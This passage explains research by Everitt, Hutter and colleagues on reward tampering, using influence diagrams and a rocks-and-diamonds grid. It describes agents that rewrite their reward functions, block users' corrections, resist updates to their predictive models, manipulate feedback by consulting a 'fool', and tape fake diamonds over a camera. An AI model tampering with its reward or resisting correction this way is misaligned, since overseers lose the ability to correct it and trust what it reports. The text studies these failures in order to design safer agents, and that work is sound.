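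A designer can use the criterion to repair an objective. For the recommender, the designer could stop rewarding actual clicks and instead reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The path through the influenced opinions then no longer reaches the utility node. The algorithm may still change what the user thinks, but doing so doesn't increase its reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on originally. If its training data include users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, some of the incentive to change opinions may return.

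In a diagram with several decisions, if every path from a node to the agent's utility passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a robot may wipe its foggy camera lens because a clean lens helps it choose its next action, even though the clean lens itself earns no reward.

The diagrams do not show whether a path that involves tampering is worth more to the agent than a harmless one, and drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. *Agent Incentives* also notes that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in them. Its theorem covers only a single decision, though this can be the choice of a whole policy. The tampering models contain a decision for every time step, and they rely mainly on the simpler point that there is no influence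 without a path.

### The reward function as a variable

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2019) uses these diagrams to study agents that can change their own reward function. It starts from the standard Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state $S_t$ and the agent's action $A_t$, and the reward $R_t$ depends on the state. Such models ordinarily assume that the reward function is fixed and that maximising reward completes the designer's task.

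The paper drops this assumption and separates two reward functions. The *implemented* reward function is the one that actually calculates the agent's reward, usually a program on a nearby computer. The *intended* reward function would encourage the task that the designer wants done. Both use the same formula $R$ with different settings, which the paper writes as $\Theta_t$ for the implemented function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the intended function. The agent's observed reward and the intended reward are then

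$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t),\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The settings can change at each step according to the distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\Theta_*,S_t,A_t)$. It covers both the agent's influence, through its action $A_t$, and the user's updates, which depend on what the user actually wants, $\Theta_*$. Everitt and colleagues call this model a Markov decision process with a modifiable implemented reward function. Unlike the 2018 graph, its graph has no policy node and shows the agent's choices as decision nodes.

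Two kinds of path lead from the first action to later rewards. The path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ represents ordinary work, such as moving a diamond to where the user wants it. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ represents changing the function that calculates the reward. A standard agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards, whichever path they come by. The paper claims that such agents *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the implemented reward function. The claim cannot be stronger, because the path shows only that tampering could increase the agent's reward. Tampering would not increase it if, for instance, the reward function already gave every state the maximum.

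An agent can influence $\Theta_t$ without tampering. For example, a cleaning robot that misses a corner may prompt its owner to adjust its reward function. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. These usually include that the agent does not change the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Under their definition, an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

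Some cases of agents changing their own reward are real or nearly so. Certain versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. In experiments in the 1950s, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that activated it and forgot to eat and sleep. In a hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

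### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward in each step depends on what is in a goal area:

$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter can be +1 or −1. In one example, a grid has one diamond, two rocks and a goal area with room for all three. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the implemented function starts with the signs reversed. The user intends to correct it, and the agent can change the parameters or prevent the correction.

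Once the objects are in place, the possible results have these values per step:

| In the goal area | Implemented parameters | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond and both rocks | Both +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both rocks | As at the start | 2 | −2 |
| The diamond | As intended | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent aims for the first result. It sets both parameters to +1, stops the user from changing them back, and pushes everything into the goal area. It observes a reward of 3, the highest possible, even though the user would have been better off with an empty goal area. Observed reward is lowest in the one case where the agent does what the user wants, so anyone who compares agents by observed reward will pick the wrong one.

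### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The remedy is again current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. When the agent chooses an action at time $k$, it scores every future state with the reward function in place at time $k$. The objective changes from

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The first action now depends on $\Theta_1$, and no path leads from $A_1$ to $\Theta_1$ because the action comes later. The agent might do better with a different present reward function, but it cannot change the present one. It can still change $\Theta_2$, but $\Theta_2$ no longer calculates the rewards for which the agent chose its first action, so the path that gave it an incentive to make that change, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, is gone.

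The idea that an agent should evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function predates the diagrams, which show why the method works and what problems it leaves open. Everitt and colleagues write that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem it addresses, while designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He proposed the method for these agents in 2007. Everitt and colleagues also list Daniel Dewey's 2011 work among the earlier discussions of the method, along with Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper and their own group's 2016 paper on self-modification.

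The agent must be able to find out what reward the current reward function would give a state without visiting that state. The 2019 version calls this query access. In the grid, the designer can provide it by giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which parts of the grid are the parameters. In many real systems, the reward function is a program that the agent could call, but the program must be able to process the agent's representation of the world.

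Planning ahead does not by itself prevent reward tampering. Many systems learn to predict rewards from past rewards, then plan with these predictions. Such an agent might change its reward function's parameters by accident a few times, learn that a certain change is followed by high reward, and plan to make that change again. Its plans are much like those of a current-RF agent until it first receives some tampered rewards. After that, the more accurately it predicts its reward, the more likely it is to tamper.

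In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the method in a version of the grid based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word "reward" so that rocks gave reward, and then collected rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone. It received less observed reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

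The agent in the experiment learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could get into the goal area, and maximised whichever quantity the current reward description specified. It did not plan with a model. Everitt and colleagues had built in both the separation between the two quantities and the location of the description. The result shows that the objective leads to the right behaviour when this division is supplied, but it provides little evidence about worlds in which the agent has to work out the division itself.

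### Considering or ignoring a change of objective

Current-RF optimization does not specify how an agent should expect itself to act later. If the reward function changes between the first and second steps, the second action will serve a different objective from the first. An agent rewarded for rocks may fill the goal area with them and then, once the function rewards only diamonds, push them out. Economists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. The diagram represents it as a game between several agents, one per time step, each with its own rewards.

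A *TI-considering* agent takes these changes into account, TI being short for time-inconsistency. It plans backwards. It first works out what its last self would do in every possible state and with every possible reward function, then what the self before that would do, and so on back to the present. This corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. Its diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3,$$

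where $R^1_3$ is the reward at time 3 as calculated by the first reward function. The agent's first action can change the second reward function, which changes its second action, which changes the world in ways that the first reward function cares about. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation in the form of a path. Everitt and colleagues accordingly claim that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to influence its future reward function, not to get higher scores from it but to keep its later actions in line with its present objective.

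In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the TI-considering agent scores all three results with the wrong function it started with. If it sets both parameters to +1, its later selves will collect everything, which is worth $-1+2=1$ per step by that function. If it lets the user make the correction, its later selves will bring in the diamond, which is worth −1. If it keeps the original function, it will collect both rocks, which is worth 2. It therefore doesn't set both parameters to +1, as the standard agent does, but it also stops the user from correcting the function. The intended reward is then −2, worse than with the standard agent.

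A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses its action as if its later selves would still pursue its present objective, although they will actually pursue whatever objective they have by then. Everitt and colleagues therefore need two diagrams for this agent, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the agent treats it when it plans. In the second diagram, the later reward function $\Theta_2$ does not affect the later action, so there is no link between them. Without that link, no path remains from $\Theta_2$ to the first agent's rewards, and Everitt and colleagues claim that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future reward functions.

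This claim assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If another player could read the agent's reward function and offer the agent better terms for having a different one, the agent would have a reason to change it. The claim also assumes that the current reward function scores only things like rocks and diamonds, not the settings of later reward functions.

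In the grid, the TI-ignoring agent expects to collect rocks whatever happens to the parameters. It values each plan at 2 per step, minus any time lost, so it will not use even one step to keep the user away. Once the user corrects the reward function, the agent evaluates the future with the corrected version. It pushes out any rocks it has already collected and brings in the diamond, so the observed and intended rewards are both 1.

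But the agent has no more incentive to help with the correction than to prevent it. If the shortest way to a rock led across a parameter tile, the agent would cross the tile and reverse its own objective. In a more serious example from the 2019 version of the paper, an agent rewarded for diamonds can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent can predict that its user, who wants only a million diamonds, will try to change its reward function when there are enough. It starts the process anyway because its current reward function counts every diamond. The agent won't interfere when the user corrects the reward function, but the correction will make no difference because the process will already be running.

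Designers could penalise such behaviour, for instance by giving a negative reward for stepping on a parameter tile. It is unclear whether they can specify adequate penalties for a more complicated world, and Everitt and colleagues think experiments may be the best way to find out. A TI-considering agent does have a reason to protect its reward function from accidents and hackers, which is an advantage when the function is already right and nobody will need to change it.

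Designers may also get one type of agent when they wanted the other. According to the 2019 version, which draws on work by Orseau and Armstrong, the learning method SARSA may produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones. SARSA evaluates an action by what the agent actually does next, including anything it does because its objective has changed. Q-learning evaluates it by the best action available next. The two methods look very similar, so a small choice in the training code could determine whether an agent resists correction.

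### Learning the intended reward function

Current-RF agents judge outcomes by the implemented reward function, even if they know it is wrong. In *direct learning*, the agent instead tries to maximise the intended reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The agent cannot observe $\Theta_*$, so it uses the implemented functions and the user's updates as evidence about $\Theta_*$. The value reinforcement learner of 2016 similarly used its reward as evidence about a true utility function.

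In the diagram for this agent, an arrow runs to every reward from $\Theta_*$, and none runs from the implemented functions. A change to $\Theta_2$ can therefore affect the agent's reward only by affecting what the agent does next. By the rule about paths through later actions, the agent's only reason to influence $\Theta_2$ is to make it more informative about $\Theta_*$, which is what the paper claims for direct learning. The agent may still have a reason to influence its implemented reward function, but only in a way that most users would welcome.

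Suppose the agent in the grid gives probability one half to the user wanting only diamonds and one half to the user wanting only rocks. If it acts without further information, collecting both rocks is worth $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-2)=0$ per step, and collecting the diamond is also worth 0. If it waits for the user to correct the function, it will know which to collect and can expect $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(1)=1.5$. It therefore prefers that the correction go ahead. Setting both parameters to +1 gains it nothing, because it learns nothing about the user from a change it knows it made itself.

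The agent cannot plan to convince itself of anything either. On average, the evidence it expects to see leaves its beliefs where they are,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid\text{evidence})\mid\pi\big]=P(\Theta_*=\theta),$$

whichever policy $\pi$ it follows. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter had to restrict the agent's actions to get a similar guarantee. In direct learning it follows from Bayes' rule, provided that the agent uses a single consistent set of beliefs about the world and the evidence.

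Such beliefs may still be wrong. The agent needs to know how likely each update is, given what the user wants and what has happened, including any tampering. It cannot learn this from experience, because it never sees $\Theta_*$. The designer has to specify the relationship, and the good behaviour of direct learning depends on the designer getting it right. In an example from the 2019 version, the agent can ask either an expert, who answers truthfully, or a fool, who approves of everything. If the designer gives both the same credibility, the agent may ask both and average their answers. More evidence of this kind will only make it more confident. To keep such a mistake correctable, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its beliefs on this relationship, so that it has no reason to resist changes to them.

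Armstrong calls this model conceptually similar to his own approach to learning a reward online, although his approach uses complete histories of actions and observations.

The *counterfactual reward function* requires less interpretation of tampered evidence. The designer specifies a safe policy, perhaps one trained in a sealed-off simulation to less than human ability. The agent works out what the implemented reward function would have become if the safe policy had chosen the actions, and uses that function to score what actually happens. The diagram includes the variables twice, once for actual events and once for counterfactual ones. The agent's actual actions cannot affect the counterfactual events, so no path runs from those actions through the counterfactual reward function to the reward.

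According to the paper, an agent with a counterfactual reward function can again benefit from influencing the implemented function only by learning what the user would have done in the imagined world. This assumes that the safe policy really is safe, meaning that the user's conditions for a good reward function would hold under it, and that the agent can predict events in the imagined world well enough.

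In the grid, a safe policy would have left the parameters alone, and the user would have changed them to favour the diamond. Once the agent works this out, it brings in the diamond, even if someone has meanwhile set the real parameters to +1. A direct-learning agent does the same if the designer has specified its beliefs correctly. Both agents get an intended reward of 1, like the TI-ignoring agent, but they also have a reason to keep the user able to correct them. Since they expect to learn more about their objective, they may hesitate to start something like the unstoppable diamond process.

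The disadvantage is that these agents have to do more reasoning than a TI-ignoring agent, which only has to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. A direct learner has to infer a hidden reward function, and a counterfactual agent also has to simulate a history that never took place. For systems that only answer questions, Armstrong has suggested a way to get a similar effect with less reasoning. A random process decides whether anyone reads an answer, and the system learns only from answers that nobody reads, so it cannot gain reward by influencing readers.

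### From the 2019 version to the 2021 version

The first version of the paper treated feedback tampering separately from changes to the reward function. In its diagram for feedback tampering, the user supplies feedback $D_t$ at each step, and a reward model turns all the feedback so far into a reward function. The agent could raise its reward by influencing the feedback instead of the state of the world. The 2021 version counts this as reward function tampering. Rewriting the program and misleading the people who train it both influence the implemented function by breaking conditions that the user relies on, so a single variable $\Theta_t$ can represent either.

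In the 2019 model, the reward function is external to the agent when the agent rewrites it, but the reward model is part of the agent when the agent manipulates its feedback. The 2021 model uses the same nodes for both cases.

A calculation in the 2019 appendix shows what the standard agent gains from manipulated feedback. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. For each, it can search for a rock, which always succeeds, search for a diamond, which succeeds one time in four, or ask the fool, who in this example always answers "rock". It receives a reward of 1 for each find that matches the latest feedback. Searching for diamonds twice gives an expected reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, while asking the fool and then finding a rock gives a certain reward of 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent evaluates the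 rock by the expert's earlier answer, so it gives the same plan a value of 0 and searches for diamonds. Direct learning and the counterfactual method also give the plan a value of 0, as long as the designer has correctly described the fool as uninformative or chosen a safe policy that never visits the fool.

When feedback trains the reward function, the TI-considering agent loses most of its appeal. In the 2019 version's example, an expert and a fool both chase the agent around a grid to give it their opinions. The agent runs from both at first, because it defends whatever objective it currently has. If the expert catches it first, it then runs only from the fool, and if the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert. Such agents looked better in the 2019 grid without feedback, because the reward function there started out correct and an agent that protected it would do what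 the user wanted. In the case worked through above, the function starts out wrong, and protecting it produces the worst result for the user.

The 2021 version also renamed "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware" agents to TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents, and "uninfluenceable reward modeling" to direct learning. It replaced the term incentives to tamper with instrumental goals. It also added the intended reward function to the basic model of reward function tampering. The 2019 model included only the reward function the agent had, and its initial setting represented the user's wishes.

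## Reward inputs and the agent's predictive model as parts of the world

Current-RF optimization removes an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function, but the agent may still be able to gain reward by changing the function's input. In the grid with changeable parameters, the reward function received the true state of the world, $S_t$. Most real reward functions receive only sensor data, such as a camera image. If the function gives a picture of a diamond the same reward as a real diamond, the agent can get that reward by putting a picture in front of the camera, and using the current function rather than a later one does not prevent this.

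### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering. In their model, neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state. Both receive an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent's actions can change $\Theta^O_t$ as well as $S_t$. Because a single observation may leave out a great deal, the agent's policy and the reward function may both use the whole history of observations and actions.

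In a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to its right. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and visits to another tile add fake rocks. The fakes cover part of the view and move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Suppose each observed diamond earns the agent 1 per step. The grid contains one real diamond, so the agent can earn 1 per step without using fake diamonds. If it covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area, it can earn up to 4 per step.

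In the diagram, honest work follows the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. The agent moves the diamond, the camera records it, and the reward function counts it. Tampering follows the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, which bypasses the diamonds' positions. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal of tampering with the inputs of its reward function.

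Some changes to the observations are harmless. If the agent turns its head, the camera shows a different part of the room, as the designer expects. Under the paper's definition, the agent tampers only if it changes the relationship between observations and task-relevant features beyond the range the designer intended. The definition refers to task-relevant features so that it covers cases such as holding a picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relationship between the image and the world as a whole is unchanged, but the image no longer shows how many diamonds are in the goal area.

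Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme case, since it gives the agent direct control over its inputs. In a more ordinary hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In a real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only looked to people as if it was holding the object. The boat-racing program that went round in circles, by contrast, exploited a badly chosen reward function, but the points it collected were real points in the game.

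Everitt and colleagues mention "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output, but *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for tampering with the observation channel.

### One camera or two

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function can no longer see where it is going if it covers the lens. In the diagram, this drawback appears as a path from each observation through the agent's next action to later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to keep its observations informative.

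Suppose an agent with a covered lens finds the goal area only half the time. Tampering then yields an average reward of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ per step, still more than the 1 it could get honestly. Honest work would yield more only if the agent got lost more than three-quarters of the time. A capable agent can also learn to get lost less often. The 2019 version of the paper points out that it would do well to explore first, memorise the way to the goal area, and only then collect the fake diamonds.

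If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover it and still see through its own. Tampering is then worth the full 4. Separate observations remove the agent's only reason to keep the reward function's input accurate, even though they may look like a safeguard.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy, modeled on current-RF optimization, is for the agent to evaluate future states with the camera as it is now, just as it evaluates them with its present reward function. The 2019 version explains that this is difficult because, although the designer can usually give the agent access to the reward function, the relationship between the world and a camera image is highly complex and outside the designer's control, and nobody has a program for it that the agent could use.

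The designer can also base the reward on the full history of actions and observations, which shows exactly what the agent has done. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, the designer can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. In the grid, the agent would have to take one step up, one step to the right, and then stop. A visit to the tile with the fake diamonds would end the reward, whatever the camera showed afterwards. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever such a policy exists, there is a history-based reward function that avoids RF-input tampering.

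This solution has little practical use, because a designer who knows the right policy could program it into the agent. A useful reward function must detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to find an efficient way of completing it. That is hard if the agent can influence the evidence. History-based rewards also do not prevent the agent from rewriting the reward function, because the original function cannot penalise the agent once another has replaced it.

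### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed rewarding an agent according to its model of the world instead of its observations. He began with his own desire for his dogs to be happy. When they are out of sight, he relies on his mental model, in which they are probably resting in the kitchen. A film can show him things that are not there without changing what he believes about the dogs.

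Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment. AIXI averages over all programs that fit its history, but this agent uses the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$. The program may include random events. As it runs, it passes through a series of internal states $z$, which represent what is happening in the world. The utility of a history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

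the average of the utilities of everything that may be happening, weighted by how probable it is given what the agent has done and observed.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a variable that works like a switch. It takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also replace its view of the switch with any value. If it keeps watching the switch, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. The agent keeps watching because replacing its view would force it to guess every time, which averages only 0.5.

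For this to work, the agent's model must distinguish the switch from the agent's observation of it. The agent can learn the difference by experiment. If it replaces its observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value returns. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for the switch.

The utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations; otherwise the agent could not account for having blocked its own view. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, adds that the utility must be a function of the entire history because the model depends on the entire history. Belief-based rewards are therefore a special case of history-based rewards. Their advantage is that the agent's beliefs summarise a long history and contain all the information it uses to plan.

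Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the world keeps changing at random, so the agent always needs new observations. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe.

A second difficulty is that the designer has to say what is valuable before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions to match to parts of the model later. For example, to reward the health of a particular person, the designer could supply that person's name, address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches the descriptions, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard expects that people who build agents for the physical world will know enough about it to write adequate descriptions.

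### The predictive model as a variable

Hibbard left the agent's physical implementation out of his framework, but the 2021 paper includes part of it in the diagram. At each step the agent has a belief state $B_t$, which summarises the relevant parts of its history. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$. A predictive model with settings $\Theta^{PM}_t$ turns the history into belief states and predicts the results of the agent's actions.

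New observations change the belief state at every step, but only further training or tampering changes the predictive model itself. The agent's actions can influence the model's later settings, so $\Theta^{PM}_2$ is a node in the diagram, like the later reward function. Unlike a reward function, which may run on a separate computer, the predictive model is part of the agent's own reasoning.

A change in the predictive model can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose the world has two possible states, with the diamond inside or outside the goal area, and the reward equals the first number in the belief state. If the predictive model lists the probability of "inside" first, the agent prefers the diamond inside, but if the model changes to list that probability second, the agent prefers the diamond outside.

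| What the agent believes with 90% confidence | First model's belief state | Reward | Second model's belief state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is inside | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| The diamond is outside | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

Under the first model, the agent brings the diamond in. If the second model replaces the first and the reward function stays the same, the agent pushes the diamond out again. Nothing has changed in the world, and the agent is as well informed as before.

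This is the time-inconsistency that a changing reward function also causes, and again the agent can either consider it or ignore it. For a TI-considering agent, the diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The superscript in $B^1_3$ marks the belief state that the *first* predictive model would form at time 3, whatever model the agent has by then, so the agent cannot raise its reward by corrupting its later model so that it believes in diamonds that are not there. But it can control its later actions through the later model. If its engineers are about to install the second model, the agent expects a reward of about 0.9 per step if it stops them and 0.1 if it does not, so it will resist the update even if the new model predicts better. Everitt and colleagues claim that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It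 could achieve the same end by accepting the new model and changing the reward function to match.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. It expects 0.9 whether or not the engineers install the new model, so it won't spend a step on stopping them. But a later model trained on more data would contain information about the world, so the agent might still interfere to make that model more informative. The designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its later selves will not use later models as evidence. No path then leads from its action through $\Theta^{PM}_2$ to its reward, and Everitt and colleagues claim that it has no instrumental goal to influence its later predictive models.

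Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model and its belief states are private. For example, if traders could read the agent's forecasts and act on them, the agent might gain by changing the model that produces them.

The TI-ignoring agent still has a reason to make observations, because they improve the beliefs its present model will form. But it has no reason to protect the model from damage. It will also push the diamond out of the goal area if its engineers install the second model without adjusting the reward function. The 2019 version suggests continuing to train the reward function as the agent's representation of the world changes.

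That version included the agent's memory as a node, but not its predictive model. In that diagram, the only path from the agent's memory to its later reward runs through its next action, so its only reason to influence its memory is to make it more informative. The agent therefore has no reason to forget an inconvenient fact just to believe it is owed more reward.

### When belief-based rewards prevent tampering

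The agent's belief states depend on its observations, so a path still runs from $\Theta^O_2$ through $O_2$ and the belief state to the reward. The claims about the predictive model therefore do not show that the agent will leave its camera alone. However, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the camera. It knows that it has taped a diamond to the lens, so seeing one does not make it more confident that a real diamond is in the goal area.

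Whether this is enough depends on the reward function. Suppose the reward equals the probability the agent assigns to the diamond being in the goal area. As in direct learning, an agent that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to raise that probability just by changing what it observes, so covering the lens does not increase its expected reward.

Suppose instead that the reward is 1 whenever the probability is at least one half, and that the agent starts at exactly one half. If it looks, it will find the diamond half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If it covers the lens, the probability stays at one half and it receives 1 for certain. The agent therefore has a reason to stay ignorant, even though it has not deceived itself. Requiring a probability close to 1 would give it a reason to look. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is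 complete, so that the agent has a reason to make its progress visible.

The solution also requires the belief states to represent progress on the task. They cannot contain more information than the history does, and training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the diamond only if some later observation could reveal where the diamond is. The grid meets this condition because the agent's view is clear at the start, and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake.

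The reward function must then interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. This is difficult because a good model represents the fake diamonds as well as the real one, so the reward has to depend on the right concept. According to the 2019 version, the agent's representation may contain no clear boundary between the state of the camera and the state of the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues argue that belief states are interpretable at least in principle, because an agent that does not tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. Further training can still change that relationship.

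The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Systems that plan with a learned model sometimes find plans that exploit the model's errors. These plans have a high predicted reward but work badly in the real world. Everitt and colleagues wrote in the 2019 version that this does not contradict their claims, which concern the planner and the model together. In these failures, the planner alone is the agent, and the model is part of its environment. They consider such failures less dangerous than reward tampering because the system usually becomes ineffective, rather than remaining capable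 and pursuing the wrong goal.

### The combined model

An agent with belief-based rewards may still rewrite its reward function, and a current-RF agent may still fool its own. An appendix to the 2021 paper therefore combines belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-RF optimization in a single diagram, which also shows the observations. At time $k$, such an agent maximises

$$\sum_t R(B^k_t;\Theta^R_k),$$

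where its present predictive model forms the belief states and its present reward function scores them. Changing the later reward function or the later model does not affect this sum, and covering the lens does not help if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for this agent.

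The designer can also treat the two parts differently. An agent that considers changes to its predictive model but ignores changes to its reward function would have a reason to protect its model from damage, but it would not resist changes to its objective in order to influence its later actions. Direct learning can also use belief-based rewards, but the designer must then restate the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs.

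All of the paper's solutions except history-based rewards keep a sensitive variable off the paths by which the agent can gain reward. The agent either uses the variable's current value, as with the predictive model and in current-RF optimization, or has a reward that depends on a hidden variable it cannot influence, as in direct learning.

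## Two readings: the critique adopted, or the reward channel repaired

By 2021 the diagrams included three things an agent's actions could change: the reward function, the information this function receives, and the predictive model the agent reasons with. On one reading, Everitt and his colleagues had adopted the embedded-agency critique, because they now treated parts of the agent as ordinary variables in the world. On the other, they had repaired AIXI's reward channel and otherwise kept AIXI separate from the world. Both readings go back to 2019, when Everitt discussed the first version of the paper online with readers who knew the critique.

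### What Everitt set out to learn

Everitt told these readers that the paper completed several years of work, and that one of its main goals was to find out "whether it is possible to redeem RL [reinforcement learning] from a safety viewpoint", or whether safe general AI would need a rather different framework. He had first sorted the problems of reinforcement learning into categories and checked which solutions applied to which. Causal graphs helped with this, and influence diagrams helped more, because every problem corresponded to an undesired path and nearly every solution removed one.

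The 2021 version opens with the same question of whether capable agents will always find shortcuts to their reward. If they will, there is a limit to how far anyone can safely scale up reinforcement learning. In their 2019 blog post, Everitt and colleagues explained that they wanted a precise answer because nobody has to guess which agents are safe when there is a clear design principle and a sharp description of the problem it solves.

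A project with this aim needs a model in which agents can tamper with their reward, but not a general theory of agents that are part of their worlds. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues claim only that reward tampering can be viewed as one issue of embedded agency, since people often consider the reward process part of the agent. That reason is weaker for AIXI, whose reward comes from the environment. In AIXI's framework, rewiring the reward circuit is an event in the outside world, and an agent can plan it without modeling itself as part of that world.

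The paper also leaves aside subsystem alignment, one of the critique's four problem areas. Everitt and colleagues say they deal only with outer alignment, which concerns whether the process that trains a system rewards the right thing. Inner alignment, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss under subsystem alignment, concerns whether the trained system pursues that thing or some objective of its own.

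### The case for adoption

One reader objected that the model was not yet "fully naturalized" (an older word for embedded), because it neatly labels the actions that affect the agent's goals, when in reality these would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. Everitt replied that "the model is naturalized in the relevant way". The agent chooses from a set of available actions, and these change the environment and produce some reward. People label parts of the environment "reward function" and "state" to separate the effects they would like the agent to use from the ones they would not. According to Everitt, current-RF optimization does not rely on these labels. The agent only needs to be able to query its reward function, and a designer could easily give an embedded agent that ability.

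Suppose a robot's reward program is a file on its disk, and it returns 1 for each diamond in the goal area. To evaluate a plan, the robot predicts the resulting state of the world, including the disk, and runs the current program on that prediction. One plan replaces the file with a program that always returns 1,000 and leaves the only diamond outside the goal area. The current program returns 0 for this plan because it counts no diamonds in the goal area. It returns 1 for a plan that moves the diamond there, so the robot chooses that plan. The robot has to be able to run the current program, but it can treat the file like any other in its predictions.

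In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state can be treated as the physical state of the entire universe, which includes the robot's casing, disk and processor. The diagram shows some of these as separate nodes because the designer wants to know whether the agent would gain by changing them. Discussing other diagrams, Everitt described how much "to pack" into each node as a modelling choice, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes.

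Armstrong reaches a similar view of the labels in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. In the approach he and his co-authors use, an agent has a policy, and a rule $\rho$ gives the probability that each reward function is the right one, given the history of actions and observations. The model of feedback tampering splits each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which give the agent information about the reward function. The agent estimates the reward function from the data by a fixed procedure and has no other access to the user's true reward function. Armstrong concludes that from the agent's perspective the true reward function is "essentially part of" the environment, and that it makes no difference to the agent that somebody designed the nodes this way.

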